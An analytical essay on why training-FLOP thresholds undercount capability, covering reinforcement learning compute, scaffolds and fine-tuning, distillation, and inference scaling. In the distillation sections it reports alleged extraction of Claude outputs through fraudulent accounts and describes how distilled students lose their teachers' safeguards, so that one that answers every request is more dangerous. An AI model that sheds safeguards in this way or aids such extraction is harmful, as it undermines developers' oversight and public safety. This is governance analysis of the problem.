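Reinforcement learning takes place before release and uses the same chips as pretraining, so its FLOP are training compute by any ordinary definition. A complete total must cover the compute used to generate every attempt, including the failures, and to update the model afterwards. The usual 6ND estimate includes none of this.

The omission was small at first. Ord roughly estimates that reinforcement learning added 1 percent to pretraining compute for the earliest reasoning models, and he supposes 10 percent for o3 as an illustration. In July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart that suggested equal amounts of compute for the two stages. That November, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. No developer seems to have published the split for the leading models of 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding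 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company now measures and reports, but a company-wide allocation would not by itself show how much reinforcement learning went into any one model. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) mentions that Anthropic maintains thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, which suggests that the amount is large.

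The share matters because each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning costs more than the one before. The table below starts from reinforcement learning equal to 0.1 percent of pretraining compute and assumes that Ord's slope of about 15 AIME points per factor of ten continues to hold:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute | Gain on AIME |
|---|---|---|
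| from 0.1% to 1% | 1.01× | about 15 points |
| from 1% to 10% | 1.09× | about 15 points |
| from 10% to 100% | 1.8× | about 15 points |
| from 100% to 1,000% | 5.5× | about 15 points |

Scores on a test with a maximum of 100 percent can't keep rising at that rate, and the slope will differ on other tests. But achieving the same gain can add almost nothing to total training compute or more than quintuple it, depending on how much reinforcement learning the developer has already done.

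A developer that pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and uses as much again for reinforcement learning has used 1.2 × 10^26 in total. An outsider who knows only the model's size and the amount of pretraining text would estimate half that. Publishing the total would correct this error but would not show how the developer split the compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Two models could each use 10^26 FLOP, one with 1 percent of it for reinforcement learning and the other with 50 percent. The second would have about half as much pretraining compute, which raises its reducible loss by about 11 percent under the original Chinchilla constants. It would also have 50 times as much reinforcement learning compute, which adds about 26 points on AIME by Ord's slope.

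## What can fine-tuning and added tools do to a finished model?

After a developer finishes training a model, people can still improve it in two main ways. They can fine-tune it on a small, chosen set of examples, which changes its parameters. Or they can leave the parameters alone and write a scaffold or harness, which is software built around the model.

A scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model replies with text that names an action, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text the model sees next. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Many scaffolds also divide a task among several copies of the model, or keep notes to work around the limit on how much text a model can handle at once.

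Fine-tuning takes little compute because it uses little text. Training compute for a model of a given size is proportional to the number of tokens, according to the 6ND formula. OpenAI taught GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser by fine-tuning it on about 6,200 human demonstrations, which Davidson and colleagues estimate at 10 to 25 million tokens. Pretraining had used 300 billion tokens, so fine-tuning added about 0.01 percent to the training compute. A scaffold adds no training compute, but it takes engineers' time and often more computation per task.

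### The survey behind the compute-equivalent gain

Davidson's team introduced the compute-equivalent gain in 2023 to compare such improvements. Their survey covers five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. The table gives one example of each.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Computation per use |
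|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts and maths | 0.1% | 1× |
| Chain of thought: a prompt to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
| LATS: a scaffold that searches through possible actions | over 10 on programming | none | 80× |
| Verifier: a second model that rates 100 solutions | over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200× |
| Minerva: fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10% | 1× |

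The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment for governments, sums up the survey as finding roughly a fivefold gain for less than 1 percent of the pretraining compute. But the gains vary widely from task to task. Toolformer showed no gain in translation, even though it had a translation tool. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, showed a gain of more than 3,900-fold at following instructions and none on many other language tests.

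These figures are uncertain because Davidson's team ran no experiments and based each one on a single published paper. They usually looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger model without the enhancement. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier solved more maths problems than a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier was equivalent to at least a 26-fold increase in training compute. The method overstates the gain if the larger model was trained inefficiently. This happened with chain of thought, where the larger model had too little training for its size, and estimates based on newer models were lower.

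Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their methods do well. A huge gain may only mean that more pretraining hardly helps on that test. Minerva, combined with a vote among many answers, had an estimated gain of 1,200,000 on one set of maths problems, but that figure was extrapolated from a few data points, and the survey says that some of these estimates seem implausibly high. For many scaffolds no gain can be calculated, because a bare model can't browse the web or run a program however much compute was used to train it.

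The definition also allows the gain to be measured in two ways. Davidson's team asked how much more compute the plain model would need to match the enhanced one. The alternative is to ask how much less compute the enhanced model could have used and still matched the plain one. The two answers differ if an enhancement helps large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues later used the second version and wrote the gain as a function of compute, so it can vary with the amount of compute.

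Davidson's team has little confidence in any single estimate but considers them informative together. They seem to support the claim that cheap additions can improve a model as much as a large increase in training compute, but not any particular multiplier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate from Anthropic that enhancements after pretraining add a further threefold gain in efficiency each year. If accurate, that would slightly exceed the 2.7-fold yearly gain Ho and colleagues found for pretraining.

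### The same model in different scaffolds

Newer studies avoid several of these problems by testing one model in several scaffolds. Some of the largest differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize in which agents play puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many moves an agent needs compared with people.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the 25 public games in ARC Prize's standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to lost memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record grew too long, dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the score rose to 38.3 percent and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. *NVIDIA-labs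 OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1 percent for the same model on the same games, in a harness that let it simulate each game in code and keep a longer-term memory.

GPT-6 Astra shows the same effect on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. On the games it solved in both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens in the one with memory features, so extra computation can't explain the gain.

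Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in ARC Prize's own test (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and NVIDIA later reported 100 percent with its agent system. NVIDIA's result covers only the public games, and the test conditions differed, so the 70-point difference does not cleanly measure the agent system's effect.

The first jump, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, probably came from removing a handicap, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and the standard harness took that reasoning away. This explanation probably fits the harness with a code simulator less well. The training compute was the same whether the score was 13 percent or 85 percent.

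Scaffolds make much less difference on some programming tests. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models with public parameters in three scaffolds each on 642 software tasks. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the choice of model explained 2.7 percent. Token use varied more, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

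The first two models solved more than 95 percent of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a difference. But *SWE-Serve* (2026) found no benefit from developers' own scaffolds on a test that left more room for one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each solved 75.5 percent of its tasks in a minimal scaffold, against 73.6 and 69.8 percent in their developers' scaffolds. This is probably because even a minimal coding scaffold provides a command line, which the model can use to search files, run tests and save notes. These studies compare working scaffolds with one another, so they don't show what the models could do without tools.

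### Specialised training

Teams that fine-tune a model often build a scaffold for it too, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. They are easier to separate in Cognition's further training of Kimi K3 than in most cases.

Contests that limit hardware show what teams can achieve on a small budget. In the 2025 ARC Prize contest, a team from NVIDIA topped the public leaderboard with 24.03 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles. Its fine-tuned model had only 4 billion parameters but beat far larger models on the same benchmark.

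A year later, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported a system that scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The system ran for twelve hours, using an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four modest graphics chips. ARC Prize measured 90.4 percent for Claude Opus 5, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. Frieder attributes the system's score to many complementary choices in design, training and use. The improvement since 2025 also reflects a much better base model, so comparing the two years' scores doesn't show how much the additions contributed.

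### Can a developer foresee the additions?

In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI sort improvements to a finished model into three types. *Inference gain* comes from using more computation when the model runs. *Systems gain* comes from scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. *Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data, specialised equipment or a government's expertise. The researchers call all three "non-model gains", although fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. They also expect further gains from robot bodies, from models that keep learning after release and from interactions among many AI systems.

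Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most products built on a model don't extend what the best systems can do, but they are concerned about the minority that do. A developer can test a model with the scaffolds it knows, but many outsiders will try others after release, and once someone finds a good design, anyone can copy it. Better base models also make more complicated scaffolds workable, so there are more combinations to test. The developer has even less evidence about asset gain, because it can't try out data or equipment it has no access to.

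On ARC-AGI-3, for example, an outside team used a better harness to more than double the score OpenAI had published for its own model. OpenAI was testing two ordinary settings, not looking for the maximum score, so this doesn't show that OpenAI was unable to find the better harness.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) provides a stronger example, in which AI models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. On tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, a scaffold that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22, and scaffolds from stronger models raised it further. Some of the improvement came from exploiting regularities in the tests. Even so, a developer evaluating a model today can't test it with the scaffolds that next year's models will write for it.

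Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers estimate what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for the model's absolute limit. Davidson's team had earlier advised developers to treat every test result as a lower bound and leave a safety margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy did something like this by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 percent of attempts.

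The size of asset gain is mostly guesswork. Goemans and colleagues write that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute, citing a survey by Davidson and colleagues. The survey does contain figures that high, but Davidson and colleagues doubt them. The figures are also for ordinary maths and science text, so they are weak evidence about restricted data.

Goemans and colleagues also consider an objection to their whole argument, that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Many of the best-known successes used models at or near the frontier. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) provides good evidence for this objection. It describes an automatic method for improving a harness's memory, skills and tools. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, the method raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's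 from 21.1 to 38.2. Both scores rose by about 80 percent, but the weaker model with the improved harness still scored below the stronger model without it.

*Meta-Harness* (2026) found a similar gap on a test of command-line work. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4 percent with a scaffold found by automatic search, the second-best result for that model on the test's leaderboard. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 37.6 percent with the same method, although no other scaffold on the leaderboard had done better with Haiku.

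Compute could remain a fair guide to which model is stronger if scaffolds raised every model by the same proportion, because the order of the models would stay the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree when the scaffold changes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, but only 0.15 on a test of using websites. The second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

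Goemans and colleagues respond to the objection by arguing that more people gain access to dangerous abilities as widely available models improve, even if the best results still need a frontier model. This is a separate point from the objection, since the base model can determine which system is best while fine-tuning and added tools steadily raise what any given model can do. That steady rise is the bigger problem for a threshold fixed in FLOP.

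### Is there a ceiling?

Redesigning a weapon can also get more energy from a given mass of fissile material, but only up to the amount that complete fission would release. For the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb, that limit was more than 50 times the energy the bomb released. Nobody knows a comparable limit for a fixed set of model parameters. When Claude Opus 5 scores 30 percent in one harness and 100 percent in another, no one can calculate what fraction of its potential either score represents.

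A finished model's abilities must have some limits, because a finite number of parameters can store only a finite amount of information. But a scaffold can supply outside information and let the model take as many steps as someone will pay for. Even a weak model could beat any human chess player if it could use a chess program. Any estimate of a model's maximum ability therefore has to specify its tools, the computation per task and the amount of further training, since enough fine-tuning turns the old model into a new one. Critical mass also depends on conditions, but physicists can calculate it once those conditions are specified.

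*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why testing the bare model isn't enough. Under a standard assumption about how hard certain computations are, a scaffold that runs a search can solve problems that a class of models limited to a short chain of reasoning cannot. In the paper's experiments, models were trained to imitate a scaffolded model of the same size without using a scaffold themselves, and they never quite matched it. Larger models and longer reasoning narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it.

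Davidson's team left open whether the total gain from enhancements has a ceiling. It suspected diminishing returns, because multiplying the separate gains would soon produce absurdly large numbers, but had too little data to check. There is now more evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for models in weaker and stronger scaffolds:

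| Model | Weaker scaffold | Stronger scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 points |

The scores come from different sources with different settings, and the decline isn't steady. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a difference of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4, which is newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But in *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), none of the ten new scaffolds tried on DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat the original scaffold's 70.8 percent, and the paper concludes that stronger models need less scaffolding. Specialised training can level off as well. *ImProver 2* (2026) repeatedly trained a model to improve mathematical proofs, and the gains flattened after two or three rounds, then slipped slightly.

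All these results concern particular tests and methods. *Self-Harness* (2026) applied one automatic method for improving scaffolds to the same model, GLM-5, on three tests. The score rose only from 52.0 to 55.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 46.1 to 57.0 percent on command-line tasks. On AppWorld, which tests everyday tasks in simulated apps, it rose from 44.4 to 85.0 percent. Developers have worked on software repair for years, so today's models and standard scaffolds may already capture most of the available gain there. Scores also cannot exceed 100 percent, so GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 leaves almost no room to measure what a better harness would add.

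## What happens to the count when one model learns from another?

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's ability, but its FLOP count doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

The student has more to learn from when its developer can see more of the teacher's output. A developer who has the teacher's parameters can train the student on the probability the teacher gives to every possible token, so the student also learns which alternatives were plausible. In ordinary pretraining, the target is whichever token came next in the text, and every other token counts as equally wrong. A developer who can only send the teacher questions usually gets text back, and fine-tunes the student on that text as if a person had written it.

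AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The published count for a model that learned from a larger one leaves out part of what made it capable. The same applies to McCandlish's limit for most Claude models of 2026, if any of them learned this way.

### Three totals for one student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the full cost of a distilled model. With the approximations behind the 6ND rule, it becomes:

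C = 6N_S·D_S + 2N_T·D_S + 6N_T·D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens used to train them. The terms cover training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher.

In an invented example, a teacher model with 500 billion parameters trains on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^26 FLOP. A student model with 10 billion parameters then trains on 1.7 trillion tokens, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token.

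| What the count includes | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Both of these and training the teacher | 1.0 × 10^26 |

The usual count for the student is a thousandth of the full total. It is also much smaller than the compute needed to run the teacher, because the teacher is 50 times larger than the student. If the teacher instead wrote only a billion tokens of text for the student to learn from, running it would take about 10^21 FLOP, or 1 percent of the student's own training compute, so including it would barely change the student's count.

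Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's count causes a different problem, because one teacher can have many students. If a thousand developers each train a student on it and the teacher's 10^26 FLOP is divided equally among the students, each share is 10^23. That share would shrink whenever someone trained another student, even though the existing students hadn't changed. Adding the full 10^26 to every student's count would count a single training run a thousand times.

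The compute-equivalent gain avoids this difficulty because it is based on performance. If a student trained with 10^23 FLOP does as well as an ordinary model trained with 10^24 FLOP, learning from the teacher had the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute.

### When does a teacher help?

Whether distillation saves compute depends mostly on whether the teacher's training compute is counted. Busbridge's team, from Apple and the University of Oxford, trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a law that predicts a student's loss from the student's size, the number of tokens it trains on, and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training text matter only through their effect on the teacher's loss. Two teachers with equal loss should therefore produce equally good students, even if one took ten times as much compute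 to train.

If a good teacher already exists, a student can reach a lower loss than an ordinary model trained with the same budget. This advantage disappears once the budget is large enough, though larger students keep it up to larger budgets. With plenty of text and compute, ordinary training can find the best predictions a model of that size can make, while imitating an imperfect teacher limits a distilled student.

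Distillation doesn't get around the scaling laws for pretraining. If the developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training always gives a lower loss for the same total compute. Distillation saves compute only when somebody else has trained the teacher or when the teacher has other uses.

When one developer trains both the teacher and the student, there is a limit to how far the student's count can mislead. For a student with more than about 10 billion parameters and a total budget of at least 10^25 FLOP, Busbridge and colleagues found it best to divide the compute roughly equally among training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. The student's own count would then be about a third of the total, an error that matters less than many of the other uncertainties in a FLOP count. The count could be too low by a factor of a thousand only if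 the developer used a teacher that already existed.

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student, either, because its predictions can be harder for a small student to imitate. Past some point, the student gets worse as the teacher improves. The thousandfold difference in the example above might be too large for the student to benefit fully.

These results concern loss on English web text, for students trained on the teacher's probabilities. They don't show what happens when a developer fine-tunes a model on another model's written reasoning, the practice that made distillation famous in 2025.

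### The DeepSeek-R1 students

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek used its reasoning model, R1, to train several smaller models, which it then released. DeepSeek also tested whether a small model needed to learn from R1. It started with Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, much as it had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and fine-tuned another on R1's outputs without reinforcement learning.

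| Version of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's outputs | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, so the student came fairly close to its teacher. One comparison could reflect a poor reinforcement learning run, but *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports a similar result with far less data. In that study, the same base model was fine-tuned on R1's answers to 920 old AIME problems. On newer AIME problems, another mathematics contest and GPQA, the resulting model beat the best models trained with reinforcement learning alone, although those models typically used orders of magnitude more problems and compute.

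Even if each of the 920 answers had been 32,000 tokens long, one pass through them would have taken only about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is negligible next to any threshold proposed for a whole model.

But 920 answers can't teach a model much mathematics, so the base model must already have contained most of what it needed. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, studied this in models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They measured both how often a model answers correctly on a single attempt and whether it finds the answer at least once in 256 attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance per attempt has about a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 256, so the second measure detects abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

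Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on a teacher's answers, using only questions that the student could already solve some of the time. The student became more reliable but could not solve a wider range of questions, and it did worse on the hardest ones. A model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, reportedly with 800,000 responses, did solve a wider range. They attribute the difference to new knowledge in those responses, which is plausible, but the two models also differed in how much distillation data they had.

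Another of their experiments shows the accounting problem most clearly, because the teacher and student started as the same model. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved 62.6 percent of a set of test problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to 74.8 percent. When the team fine-tuned the original base model on correct answers from the improved version, it reached 74.2 percent. Fine-tuning it on its own correct answers raised its score to only 63.4 percent. The student gained almost as much as the teacher had from reinforcement learning, but its FLOP count would include none of the compute used for that reinforcement learning.

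### Longer and less familiar tasks

A student model that matches its teacher model on a benchmark may still be weaker on other tasks. Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, suggest that a student can copy a teacher's answers without learning what kept the teacher's reasoning stable over many steps. They predict that when the teacher's skill depends on that stability, students trained only on its outputs will do worse on longer or altered tasks.

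The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't estimate how large the loss would be. The idea fits what Kim's team saw on the hardest questions, and the earlier finding that models trained to imitate a scaffolded model never quite matched it. But neither result comes from a frontier model doing days of work. If the prediction is right, a student's benchmark scores would overstate what it can do in, for example, a long cyberattack, and the teacher's uncounted FLOP would matter somewhat less.

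### What the American companies allege

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee in a memo that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on the work of American companies (Taipei Times, 2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, obtained through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven laboratories in China and attributed the largest to Alibaba (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

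| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Date of the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million, from May to July | September 2026 |

In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

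China's Ministry of Commerce first responded on behalf of the country's developers in July, saying that the accusations lacked actual evidence and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). It also said that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones, and that some already lead the world. In September, after several US agencies issued a joint advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Global Times, a Chinese newspaper).

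Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence, partly from records of their requests, but those records are private. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls on chips. The ministry denies that Chinese companies relied on distillation but also defends the practice as normal, so it is unclear how much it disputes. The ministry's point about timing is weak evidence, because fine-tuning can be quick. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

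The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a student model learned from them. Just 920 good answers were enough to greatly raise a model's scores in mathematics, far fewer than DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges or Alibaba's 151 million. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, Alibaba's exchanges would come to about 300 billion tokens, or 2 percent of the text Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters once on those 300 billion tokens would take about 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

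### How far behind are the open models?

Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download, and the strongest ones come from Chinese developers. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated from its capability index that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That estimate predates all the models of 2026, and in newer evidence the gap depends heavily on the task.

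Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 both solved nearly all of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Ruberry also reports a warning from Anthropic that GLM-5.3 rivals Claude Mythos in hacking ability, which suggests almost no lag in a field where danger is a major concern. But on the harder Terminal-Bench 4, Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as Claude Fable 5.1. These results are consistent with a lag of a few months in general ability, but that figure would be a poor guide to the lag in any one skill.

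Anthropic says the laboratories it accused owe their rapid progress "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models. A proper test would train the same model with and without the disputed data, which only the accused developers could do. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides weaker evidence. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), its founder Zhang Yiming reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If so, at least one Chinese company thought distillation would speed up its progress, though its choice doesn't tell us by how much.

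Distillation can't be the whole explanation for a model like Kimi K3. K3 is vastly larger than the student in the example, and Moonshot still had to pretrain it and train it with reinforcement learning. A developer that relies only on distillation has to wait until it can use the teacher, so its models should follow the teacher closely but not overtake it. If open models passed the frontier on a broad measure, that would be good evidence that their developers had found their own improvements.

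### The teacher still has to exist

A student model trained by another can have abilities that would ordinarily take much more compute than went into its own training. Fissile material has no equivalent, since a small piece of plutonium doesn't become critical because somebody once had a larger piece. The closest parallel is a breeder reactor, which uses one stock of fissile material to make more, but the new plutonium has the same critical mass as the old.

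The best argument for still counting FLOP is that someone must first train the teacher. The run that first produces a new ability may well be large enough to cross a threshold, even if none of the runs that train its students are. DeepSeek concluded from the 32-billion-parameter comparison that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The teacher's developer can also decide who uses it. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

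However, a student can surpass its teacher. In some of Busbridge's experiments, the student ended with a lower loss than the teacher. A developer can also train the student further with reinforcement learning after distillation, starting from the teacher's level instead of from a model that has only been pretrained.

The student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards along with its abilities. Wei and Shu describe the general problem as capability being more portable than control. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges used to train it contain little about either subject. This may be because, as Kim's results suggest, the base model already has the relevant knowledge and learns from the teacher how to use it more reliably. A student trained with 10^23 FLOP that answers every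 request could therefore be more dangerous than a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP that refuses some of them. If the teacher's developer publishes its parameters, anyone can keep training such students, and no one will be able to tell from their FLOP counts where their abilities came from.

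## How far can computation at the time of use replace training compute?

A model's training FLOP count is fixed once training ends, but its users can still choose how much computation to use for each answer. If that computation can replace training compute, a model with a modest count could perform as well as one with a much larger count.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Most ways of spending more inference-time compute let a model reason for longer or make several attempts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also lists searching through partial solutions and checking answers, which are mostly ways of organising those attempts.

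A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, about 2N operations, where N is its number of active parameters. If it must answer immediately, all its calculation has to fit into the few tokens of the answer. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it can do far more calculation, use its earlier steps, and start again if it detects a mistake. This takes very little compute compared with training. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, 10,000 tokens take about 10^15 FLOP, a ten-billionth of a 10^25 FLOP training run.

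Repeated attempts work by chance. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, ten attempts give a 1 percent chance of at least one success, a thousand give 63 percent and five thousand give 99.3 percent. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't fully independent. If the chance per attempt is zero, more attempts won't help.

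Someone also has to pick out the successful attempt. This is easy when a program can run the code or check the proof. Without such a check, users can take the most common answer, but that works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one wrong answer 40 percent of the time, extra attempts make users more likely to choose the wrong one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cautions that gains from inference-time compute are not guaranteed and depend on the task and the method of searching or checking.

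### Ord's argument about deployment

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord described two ways that computation at the time of use could undermine compute thresholds. First, users can make a released model more capable than its training compute suggests. Second, developers can use a model's extended reasoning to train a better model.

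For released models, Ord offered a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference-time compute would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. A threshold that counts only training compute would still put it at 10^24.

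Serving every user this way would be too expensive, but it is feasible for a few important tasks. Ord's rough figures for a model at the level of GPT-4 are 10^12 parameters, 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Suppose someone uses 100,000 times the usual number of tokens on each of 10,000 questions. The model then generates 10^12 tokens in total, a tenth of the number it was trained on. Generating a token takes a third of the compute of training on one, so the whole project uses about 3 percent as much compute as pretraining did.

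A revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers how inference scaling affects misuse. Someone who steals a model to get information about chemical or biological weapons needs it to perform well on only a few tasks, so inference scaling brings more models up to the required level. Harms that depend on volume are different, because inference scaling reduces how many copies of a model the same chips can run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model can then run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much computation, the chips can run only 1 percent as many.

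Ord acknowledged the main obstacle, which is that many methods reach a plateau where more computation adds nothing until researchers find a better method. He thought companies were overcoming this quickly, and pointed to a chart from ARC Prize on which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times the compute of the small model o1-mini. The chart is weaker evidence than it looks, because it combines several models. The weakest model scored about 8 to 13 percent, o1 scored 25 to 32 percent, and o3 scored 76 to 88 percent. Most of the rise comes from moving from one model to the next, so the chart doesn't show how far inference alone would have taken any one of them.

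In February 2025 Ord wrote of inference scaling "breaking" the strategy of governing AI through compute thresholds. By October he had softened this, writing that inference scaling would complicate the strategy. He pointed out that models with a lot of training also benefit from extra inference, and said the most capable models will probably still be ones that used a lot of compute.

### What is the exchange rate?

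Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI made the best-known early estimate in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their figures in orders of magnitude, which the table below converts into factors:

| Technique | Largest span in training compute | Matching span in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
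| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10× | 28× |
| Tree search in games | 40× | 40× |

As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. They also warned that techniques and fields vary too much for a precise general figure.

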